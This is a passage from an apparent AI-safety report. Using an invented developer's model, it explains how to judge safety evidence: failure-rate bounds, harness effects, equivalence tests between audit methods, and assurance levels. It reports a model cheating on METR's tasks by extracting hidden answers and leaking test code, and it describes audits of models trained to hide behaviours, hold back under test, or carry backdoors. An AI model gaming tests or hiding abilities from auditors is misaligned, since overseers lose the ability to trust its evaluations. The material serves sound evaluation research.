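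Kaur applies this arithmetic to public safety test suites. AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests, can comfortably rule out a 1% failure rate. But a model with a 0.1% failure rate would get through all 520 without a failure 59% of the time. The largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is also too few to rule out that rate. Kaur still considers safety benchmarks useful because they work well for common failures. For failures rarer than roughly 14 in a million, on Kaur's assumptions, even 100,000 prompts would not shift the odds by a factor of two, so developers need another kind of evidence.

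### From an upper bound to a degree of belief

Confidence in the claim depends partly on how plausible the claim was beforehand and how often a clean run would happen if it were true, so a 95% upper bound is not the same as 95% confidence in the claim.

Suppose the reviewer thinks the safeguards are equally likely to fail in 1% of attempts or in 0.5%. If the evaluation detects every failure, the chance of seeing none in 300 attempts is 4.9% at the higher rate and 22.2% at the lower. After such a result, the reviewer's belief in the lower rate should rise from 50% to 82%, well short of 95%. Kaur calculates that 458 trials without a failure would multiply the odds in favor of the lower rate by ten, and 915 would multiply them by a hundred.

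Larkfield can also use a stricter bound, because the exact formula works at any level of confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out this advantage over the rule of three for early clinical research. The target for each part of Lark's case is 99.3% confidence. At that level, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 494 clean trials with perfect detection and 825 with Larkfield's judge. Even then, the possibility that the clean results were due to chance would account for all of the 0.7% doubt the target allows, leaving none for the possibility that the attacks were unrealistic.

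### What counts as a trial

Evaluators can easily count more independent trials than they have. Larkfield's 300 attacks might really be 30 attacks, each reworded ten times, and filters that stop one version will probably stop the other nine. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of attempts in each family and ρ measures how strongly their outcomes go together. With ten versions of each attack and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 attacks would then carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 1.9% before any allowance for missed failures. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and prefers a statistical model that represents the dependence directly.

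Kaur found an example in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four of the prompts had produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response is more relevant to what users receive, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate it because the company did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

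The trials must also represent the attempts the claim covers. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. Prompts in the collections were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the collections represent attackers poorly, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. But finding no failures on one set of prompts doesn't limit the failure rate on another unless someone can justify the link between them. If a tenth of real attempts on Lark used a technique missing from the stored collection, and half of those succeeded, the overall failure rate would be at least 5%.

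### How hard the evaluator tried

Counting clean trials is less useful for the capability claim. Nobody expects a model to break into a hardened network in a random 1% of attempts, and the main worry is that the testers lacked the skill or time to bring out the ability.

Kaur counts a whole expert red-teaming campaign as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because the expert adapts each prompt to the last answer and the prompts are therefore not independent. To repeat the trial, a different expert must start from scratch. The confidence a campaign supplies depends on how often such a campaign would succeed against a model that has the capability, compared with how often it would report success against a model that lacks it.

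Kaur illustrates this with invented rates of 90% and 10%, which make a campaign that finds nothing nine times as likely if the model lacks the capability than if it has it. A reviewer who started at 50% confidence in Lark's capability claim would reach 90% after one such campaign, 98.8% after two independent ones and 99.9% after three. If the second rate were 85% because the team counted almost anything as a success, one campaign would raise the reviewer's confidence only to 60%. The success rate against capable models is 90% in both cases, so a reviewer who knew only that figure could not tell which evidence was stronger.

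To measure the first rate, evaluators need a positive control, a model they already know has the capability. Larkfield's red team could try its procedure on one before starting on Lark. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Even with a control, the measured rate will be too high for Lark if Lark recognises tests and holds back while the reference model doesn't.

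### How the test set-up changes a score

Elicitation also includes the software around the model, which evaluators call the harness. It gives the model its task, passes on its actions and determines what it can remember. Results from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, show how much the harness can affect measured performance.

The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, infer the goal and plan. The score compares how many actions the model takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

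ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model in September 2026. The first came from the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second came from the Provider Adapter, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

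| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but at maximum effort the gap is still almost 36 points. Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

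OpenAI had raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra later showed a large gap too.

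ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. People soon compared scores across the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

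For an inability argument, the reviewer needs results from the stronger set-up, because an attacker would use it. A developer who wanted to argue that Astra was poor at learning unfamiliar environments could have run it at low effort in the Standard harness and accurately reported 17.5%, but the conclusion would have been badly wrong. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, so they have a reason to find and fix a weak harness. They lose that reason when they are trying to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

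### How the scoring rule changes a score

The nonprofit METR measures how well AI models do long tasks. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is the time a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a horizon of 11 hours does not mean the model runs for 11 hours.

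In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it.

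| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

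The right way to score cheating depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can do useful engineering work, a stolen answer is a failure. But if a developer claims that a model can't break into networks, breaking into its own test environment may show that it has that ability, and scoring this as a failure would make the model look safer. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators using the same scoring rule could still get different results.

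Changing the test doesn't always have such a large effect. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after updating its tasks and moving to new software, and the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. A reviewer can't know in advance whether a change will have a large effect, so evaluators should report the results under each reasonable rule, as METR did.

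### A human trial with a null result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result, meaning no statistically significant effect, from the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together modelled how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence.

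Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A developer could cite this as evidence that language models gave novices no help.

The evidence for that is weak. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. They estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

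It would therefore have missed a doubling about 64% of the time, which is the false-pass rate for the claim that the models don't double a novice's odds. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a reviewer who had thought "no effect" and "double the odds" equally likely would end up only about 60% confident in "no effect".

Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. If anything, these results suggest modest help. The upper end of the interval counts against a very large effect, at least for these participants and models.

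The models dated from mid-2025, and the strongest systems available in late 2026 are much more capable. Elicitation was also limited, since participants had only four hours of training in using language models and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. A developer could not use them to show that a new model is safe in the hands of a determined novice.

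### What evaluators should record

In July 2026, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union issued its first joint guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* asks evaluators to define what they are measuring, and why, before they start. They should then record:

- the model version, the provider that ran the model and the version of the evaluation code;
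- the prompts, sampling settings and reasoning effort;
- whether the safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them;
- what they changed during elicitation and why, including settings they discarded;
- the number of trials for each item and how they scored and combined them;
- how well any automated judge agreed with people on a representative sample;
- the uncertainty in the result;
- any sign in the model's output that it recognised the test.

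Evaluators should also keep full logs of what the model and the judge did. The guidance warns against adjusting prompts on the same items that produce the final score, since the prompts might fit only those items. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustment and the rest for the final run. Keeping these items separate protects against scores that are too high. For an inability argument, scores that are too low are more dangerous, so the record of how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed matters more.

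The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of AI agents, human uplift studies or the interpretation of results. It therefore helps with only one of the methods open to Larkfield, and it doesn't say how much confidence a result from that method justifies. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents in its further guidance.

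A companion piece from Canada's industry department (ISED), *What information should AI evaluators share?*, covers evaluations of any kind. ISED asks for confidence intervals in almost every report. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87 may not be better. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. METR does this well in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, where it states that OpenAI had to approve the text, that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that readers should not treat the work as robust formal oversight. ISED accepts that evaluators must keep some details from the public, such as working methods for getting round safeguards. Evaluators can still show these to a trusted reviewer, who should therefore receive a fuller record than the public does.

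Developers often leave out basic figures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to correct for related prompts. Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each result. The network's members agree that evaluators should report each evaluation separately and describe its elicitation, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says members and industry participants could not agree on how flexible a template should be.

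A reviewer who wants to compare two results can manage with fewer entries than Kaur's template has. This is the minimum, filled in with Larkfield's invented test of its filters:

| Entry | Larkfield's record for the rate claim |
|---|---|
| Claim and scoring rule, fixed in advance | Safeguards fail in under 1% of serious attempts; any usable help counts as a failure |
| System | The release version of Lark with its filters on, identified by version number |
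| Trials | 300 stored attacks, no two of them variants of each other |
| Failures found | 0 |
| Detection | Automated judge that catches 60% of known failures; people check whatever it flags |
| Elicitation | Fixed attacks only; nobody adapted them to Lark's answers |
| Resemblance to real use | Known attacks; no evidence about newly invented ones |
| Result with its uncertainty | Failure rate below 1.7% at 95% confidence, for attacks like those in the collection |
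| Other runs on the same claim | None; an evaluator who ran several must list them all, not just the best |
| Evaluator | Larkfield's own staff |

For the capability claim, the detection and elicitation entries would include how often the same procedure succeeded on a positive control. If an evaluator leaves one of these entries blank, the reviewer shouldn't fill it with a favourable guess. A report stating only that 300 trials found no failures would seem to support Larkfield's claim of under 1%, but it doesn't support that claim once the detection rate is included.

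## Testing whether an alternative method gives equal assurance

Larkfield wants to replace expert red-teaming with its automated suite for the capability claim, because the suite is cheaper and engineers can rerun it on every new version of Lark. The reviewer will agree only if the suite gives equal assurance. Equal assurance can mean at least four things: the same procedure, the same false-pass rate, the same confidence after a pass, or the same expected harm from wrong decisions.

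In the invented case, the reviewer starts out 80% confident that Lark lacks the capability. Method A, expert red-teaming, passes 90% of models that lack the capability (safe models) and 5% of models that have it (unsafe models). Method B, the automated suite, passes 99% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. B raises fewer false alarms than A but misses twice as many unsafe models.

### Four meanings of equal assurance

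Requiring the same procedure for every model is easy to enforce, but it doesn't ensure equal assurance. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether a model does better on the published wording of test questions than on fresh wordings, which can be a sign that it saw the questions in training. In simulated audits with a planted advantage of 5 percentage points, the procedure never found the advantage with 100 questions. With 200 questions, it found it 56% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems and 84% of the time on a set of science questions. With 800, it always found it. Two developers could therefore both report a clean result even if one had used so few questions that the audit had almost no chance of finding an advantage of this size. Requiring the same procedure also excludes better methods.

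A reviewer could instead require the same false-pass rate. B doesn't meet this requirement, because its rate is 10% and the other method's is 5%. The requirement doesn't depend on anyone's starting confidence, so two reviewers who disagree about Lark can still agree on whether B meets it. But it ignores how often a method fails safe models. A method that failed every model would have a false-pass rate of zero but would be useless.

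Confidence after a pass takes both rates into account. Bayes' rule gives

confidence after a pass = (P × s) / (P × s + (1 − P) × u)

where P is the starting confidence, s is the share of safe models that the method passes and u is its false-pass rate. For A, this is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.01), or about 98.6%. For B, it is 0.792 / (0.792 + 0.02), or about 97.5%.

A pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by s/u, which is 18 for A and 9.9 for B. To match A, B would need a false-pass rate of 0.99/18, or 5.5%, whatever the starting confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use this ratio, the basis of Good's measure, only to judge the evidence, and then put the resulting confidence into the argument. A reviewer comparing methods should compare the ratios, because the final confidence also depends on the starting confidence in the model. If the reviewer had started at only 50% for the competitor's model,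 a pass from A would have given 94.7%, less than the 97.5% that B gives for Lark, even though A is the stronger method.

Neither method reaches the 99.3% that Lark's case requires. To reach it, A's false-pass rate would have to fall to about 2.5%, or B's to about 2.8%. Passing both would give more than 99.8% if their errors were independent, but the two methods may well miss the same models.

Finally, the reviewer could compare the expected harm from wrong decisions, which include holding back a safe model as well as releasing an unsafe one. Let H be the cost of a wrongful release and D the cost of a wrongful refusal. The expected cost is

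(1 − P) × u × H + P × (1 − s) × D

which comes to 0.01H + 0.08D for A and 0.02H + 0.008D for B. The two are equal when H is 7.2 times D. If a wrongful release is worse than that, A is the better method, and otherwise B is.

| Meaning of "equal" | False-pass rate B would need | Does B qualify at 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Same procedure | No rate would be enough | No |
| Same false-pass rate | 5% | No |
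| Same confidence after a pass | 5.5% | No |
| Same expected harm, if H is 100 times D | 5.4% | No |
| Same expected harm, if H is 5 times D | 12.2% | Yes |

The last row shows why a developer might favour the harm-based definition. A delay mostly hurts Larkfield, while other people bear most of the harm from an intrusion. The reviewer should set the ratio of H to D, because Larkfield could sincerely arrive at a low one.

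Equal assurance in a safety case means the same confidence in the same claim, but a reviewer should also check the false-pass rate. Of 1,000 models with 80% starting confidence, method A would pass 720 safe models and 10 unsafe ones, while method B, with a false-pass rate of 5.5%, would pass 792 safe models and 11 unsafe ones. Confidence in each released model would be the same, but one more unsafe model would reach the public under method B because it passes more models overall.

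### Running an equivalence test

Nobody knows the real values of s and u for most methods. To measure them, evaluators need models whose faults they already know, and usually they have to plant those faults themselves through training. Researchers call such models "model organisms". A comparison then goes as follows:

1. Choose the reference method, and fix its budget and its procedure for elicitation.
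2. Build a set of models with planted problems, and a set without them.
3. Fix the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance that would still be acceptable.
4. Run both methods blind, so that nobody who operates a method or scores its results knows which models have a problem.
5. Report the difference in detection rates with an interval around it.

Medical researchers use this design, the non-inferiority trial, to check that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the established one.

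For Lark's capability claim, the planted problem would be an ability to carry out intrusions, together with training to hide that ability under test.

Testing a method on models without a planted problem shows how often it raises a false alarm. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detector reported a backdoor in 12 of 48 clean models, a false alarm rate of 25%. That rate may be tolerable, but a report that covered only the poisoned models would have left it out.

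### A worked example

Suppose that, in a separate test, evaluators apply the reference method to 100 models with planted problems and the alternative method to another 100. The reference method detects problems in 90 models and the alternative in 84. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.21, so the difference is not statistically significant.

A developer might conclude from this that the methods are equally good. But as in the biology trial, a small test can miss a large difference. The question for non-inferiority is how large the loss might plausibly be. The one-sided 95% bound is

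(0.90 − 0.84) + 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) = 0.138

The alternative could be up to 13.8 percentage points worse, so it would not meet a 10-point margin if the evaluators had set one.

With 1,000 models for each method and the same detection rates, the bound falls to about 8.5 points and the alternative meets the margin. The difference is also highly significant, so the evaluators can be confident that the alternative is worse, but by less than 10 points. The term "non-inferior" is misleading here because the result establishes only that the loss is smaller than the margin someone agreed to accept.

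| Models per method | Detected by reference | Detected by alternative | Significant difference? | Largest plausible loss | 10-point margin met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 84 | No | 13.8 points | No |
| 1,000 | 900 | 840 | Yes | 8.5 points | Yes |

### When both methods test the same models

Building models with planted problems is expensive, so evaluators will often want to run both methods on the same set. They must then analyse the results in pairs. Let b be the number of models that only the reference caught and c the number that only the alternative caught. Models that both caught or both missed don't affect the difference, and its standard error is

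√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the reference again catches 90 of 100 and the alternative 84, with b = 8 and c = 2. The bound on the loss is about 11.1 points, tighter than the 13.8 from separate samples. With 1,000 models and the same proportions, the bound is about 7.6 points.

Pairing helps because the same models are easy or hard for both methods. If the methods instead missed entirely different models (b = 16 and c = 10), the bound would be 14.3 points, slightly worse than with separate samples. In that case the reviewer should probably ask for both methods, because together they would have caught all 100.

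The formula is unreliable when the methods disagree on only a few models. With b = 6 and c = 0, it gives 9.9 points, just inside the margin, but a score interval, which is more accurate for small counts, gives about 11.2. Larkfield and the reviewer should therefore agree on both the formula and the margin in advance.

The comparison needs many models even if each method is run several times on every model, because repeated runs on one model tend to succeed or fail together. The design effect corrects for the same problem in a collection of reworded attacks.

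### How large the margin should be

The effect of a 10-point margin depends on the reference method's false-pass rate. In the worked example that rate is 10%, so a 10-point loss would double it. For method A, whose rate is 5%, the same loss would triple it and lower confidence in Lark's capability claim after a pass from 98.6% to 96%.

The margin should be based on the confidence needed for the claim. To match A's confidence, B's false-pass rate can be at most half a percentage point higher than A's. If the two rates were actually equal, evaluators using separate samples would need about 10,300 unsafe models for each method to have even a 50% chance of showing that B was within that margin. If they ran both methods on the same models and the methods disagreed on only 2% of them, about 2,200 models would be enough.

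Nobody is likely to build that many for a single comparison. A smaller test can show that a substitute is much worse than the reference, but it can't show that the two methods are equal to within half a point. A developer who wants to use the substitute would have to make up for this with other evidence.

### What auditors have found in models with planted problems

The largest public comparison is by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in some versions with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker technique for half and a stronger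 one for the rest.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations, with 16 runs per model for each. The table gives some of the results:

| What the agent could use | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
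| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus scaffolded text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat plus scaffolded user sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat plus scaffolded prefilling: the tool supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat plus honesty steering: the tool alters the model's internal activations | 22.3% |

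"Scaffolded" means that a second model wrote a varied set of inputs for the tool. Without scaffolding, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often ignored useful tools, or followed false leads from noisy ones. A method's detection rate therefore depends on both the tool and its operator, and an equivalence result for one operator may not hold for another.

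These rates are low for a safety case. If the best configuration never raised a false alarm, a pass would raise a reviewer's confidence from 80% to about 90%. The test was also easier than a real audit in some respects. The agent knew a behaviour had been planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and they expect that more work on elicitation would improve the results.

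The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which was trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the easiest group. On the hardest, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat. An equivalence test that used only the easiest group would have been misleading about every tool.

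The average can also hide what a substitute fails to detect. The agent's overall success rates with Petri's transcripts and with ordinary chat were similar, at 30.9% and 35.5%. With Petri's transcripts, it identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, found the same pattern when one language model checked another's reasoning. They put misleading cues into the questions rather than planting faults in the models. GPT-4o was the best checker for three of the four kinds of cue. For the fourth, in which the user states a preferred answer, accuracy was 65.5% without a check, 64.0% after GPT-4o's check and 89.0% after GLM-5's. The evaluators should therefore set a margin for each important kind of problem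 as well as for the total, which requires still more models.

Lark's capability claim is about an ability that a model might hide, whereas AuditBench covers behaviours. A 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues is closer to Lark's claim, because human teams had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access, meaning access only to a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough for the teams to do this. In another game that year, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective. Automated auditors are easier to compare than human teams because they can repeat a test, whereas people can play such a game only once, since they can't forget the answer.

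### How aviation approves a substitute

Aviation regulators also have to decide whether a substitute is good enough, and they do it mainly by examining an argument. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify an aircraft that doesn't literally comply with a safety standard if other features compensate for this. It calls such a decision a finding of an equivalent level of safety. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) sets out the process. The applicant has to request the finding and supply the data. A local certification office drafts a memorandum, and a separate FAA directorate has to approve it before the FAA issues the certificate. The memorandum must state:

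- why the applicant needs the finding, and which regulations it concerns;
- which features of the design don't comply;
- which design changes, limitations or extra equipment compensate for them;
- how these provide the level of safety that the regulation intended.

The FAA publishes the memorandum, which also records what the operator must maintain to keep the finding valid. The directorate compares the underlying papers with similar ones from other projects to treat applicants consistently.

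DO-178C is the industry standard for developing and checking aircraft software. Its objectives become more demanding as the consequences of a failure become more serious. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts the standard as one way to comply with the regulations, "but not the only means". EASA, the European regulator, also allows alternatives in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). An alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA approves it for one product at a time.

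The most detailed instructions are in the FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011). It covers the previous version of the standard, but the FAA still listed it as active in January 2026. An applicant should describe the intent of each objective it wants to meet differently and show how the alternative meets that intent with the same level of assurance. It can support this with research findings, scientific evidence or industry best practice. The applicant should also get the FAA's agreement before starting work. If it proposes the alternative late, it should provide an analysis of the gap between what it planned and what it did. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its engineers, notes that DO-178C added the assurance case (a broader term that includes safety cases) as one way to present the reasons for an alternative.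 According to the guide, engineers will generally need specialists' help to evaluate one.

For commercial space launches, the FAA's *Equivalent level of safety* (2020) states the burden of proof more strongly. The applicant must show equivalence "clearly and convincingly", and the rule allows no substitutes for certain requirements, including basic limits on risk to the public.

These procedures don't require an applicant to measure how often the standard method and the substitute each miss a fault, because the regulator can work from the standard's list of objectives and their purposes. A reviewer of an AI safety case usually has no such list. If Larkfield proposed its automated suite as a substitute, the reviewer would first have to write down what expert red-teaming was for. One purpose is to adapt to what the model does, which a suite of fixed exercises can't do, however high its detection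 rate. Another is to test the model with the tools a real attacker would use, which Larkfield could add to the suite. Going through these purposes takes much less work than building a thousand models, so it should come before any statistical comparison.

### Whether planted problems resemble natural ones

A method that reliably finds faults planted by researchers may be poor at finding faults that emerged during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, while a fault that emerges naturally may be spread more widely.

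Planting a fault can also make an audit harder. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined published models that had a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer only yes or no, and one gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision. An auditor would struggle with that model because the training had damaged it, and nobody would deploy a model in that condition.

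Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of these models with the same rules but a gentler technique, which restored much of the lost quality. They then tried nine tools for examining model internals, including the logit lens, which shows which words a model's intermediate layers would predict. The logit lens tended to improve more at revealing a model's rule when retraining had restored more of the model's general ability. They found a similar correlation in a second collection of 19 models. Neither result proves that the damage caused the tool to fail, but a reviewer can't assume that planted problems are always easier to detect than natural ones, or always harder.

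Unrealistic models would matter less if they affected every method equally, because the difference between two methods would stay the same. The AuditBench results are evidence against this, because the choice of training recipe reversed the ranking of two kinds of method. On the easiest group of models, five tools that use model internals had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. On the models with stronger training against confession, the same tools did worse than chat by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

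Evaluators can reduce the problem by planting each fault with several recipes and reporting the results for each, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. They can also check every planted model against the original for lost knowledge, poor conversation and unnatural reasoning. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend averaging the planted model's weights with the original's, which keeps some of the fault while undoing part of the damage. Some planted faults are also more plausible than others. For instance, Wang and colleagues trained medical models to recommend lower doses for Asian patients, a bias that a model might pick up from real data.

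None of this shows how a method performs on natural faults, so evaluators should add real failures to the test set as they find them. Those will mostly be failures that some existing method detected, so the set will still underrepresent failures that existing methods miss.

### Weak references and repeated substitutions

An alternative can match a reference method that is itself poor. In AuditBench, the techniques without scaffolding succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat. With a large enough test, they would probably qualify as non-inferior by any ordinary margin, yet they all missed the hidden behaviour in about two-thirds of runs. A reviewer should therefore set a minimum standard as well as a margin. For Lark, the standard could be a false-pass rate of no more than 2.5%, which expert red-teaming does not meet.

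The test set can also be too easy. If all the planted models reveal their hidden abilities when asked, every method will score close to 100% and any substitute will appear equal to the reference. The evaluators can check for this by including a deliberately weak method, such as asking the model whether it has a hidden ability. If the weak method does as well as the reference, the test can't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

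Small losses can also add up, a problem medical statisticians call "biocreep". Suppose a method that detects 84% of planted problems replaces one that detects 90%, then becomes the reference for the next substitute, which detects 78%. After five such replacements, the method in use detects 60%, and the false-pass rate has risen from 10% to 40%. Yet each substitute would have met a 10-point margin against its predecessor in a test with 1,000 models per method.

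The simplest protection is to compare every substitute with the original reference. The FAA's findings work similarly, because each memorandum has to show equivalence to the regulation's intent, not just to the last approved substitute. This is harder to maintain for AI because the original reference will go out of date. A red-teaming procedure from 2024 may be nearly useless against a model from 2026. The minimum false-pass rate can stay fixed, but evaluators will have to measure it again on newer planted models.

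The FAA also controls what developers may say about a method it tolerates. Under its 2017 circular, a company with an established process based on the older DO-178B may keep using that process for new software under certain conditions, but it may not declare that the software satisfies DO-178C. A reviewer who let Larkfield use the automated suite could apply the same rule. Larkfield could report that Lark had passed the suite, along with the suite's measured false-pass rate, but not that Lark had passed expert red-teaming or an equivalent.

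## Comparing audits by assurance level

Evaluators can estimate how often a red team misses a dangerous model by giving the team models with planted problems. They can't easily do the same for an audit of a whole company. An auditor might spend a week attacking filters, a month reading logs and a day interviewing the head of security. Much of this work depends on documents the company chose to hand over. Each activity has its own chance of missing a problem, so no single false-pass rate describes the audit. Auditors in other fields usually grade the whole engagement instead.

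Accountants give two grades of assurance. In an annual audit they give reasonable assurance. They gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then state an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. In a review of half-year figures they usually give limited assurance. They mostly ask questions and look for odd patterns, and they conclude only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the figures are wrong. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on other matters, such as a company's carbon emissions, has the same two grades.

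Neither reasonable nor limited assurance has a percentage attached. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and ISAE 3000 allows limited assurance to range from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable. Two limited-assurance reports can therefore justify quite different levels of confidence. Brundage and colleagues also describe a persistent gap between what auditors promise and what the public tends to believe, which is that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud.

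To make this clearer for AI, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes the degree of confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which need not be favourable. For example, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### What a narrow audit can miss

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can be right about one component of a company but wrong about the company as a whole. Higher AALs are meant to rule out more of these abstraction errors.

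The auditor might examine only the company's best-behaved system. Larkfield might have research versions of Lark, a preview for business partners and an internal assistant with wider permissions than the public product. A clean report on the public product would be accurate, but readers could mistake it for a clean report on all of Larkfield's systems.

The system may also change after the audit. Larkfield could leave the model unchanged but relax a filter, give Lark a web browser or send some customers' requests to a different model. Any of these changes could make the audited system a poor guide to the one customers use.

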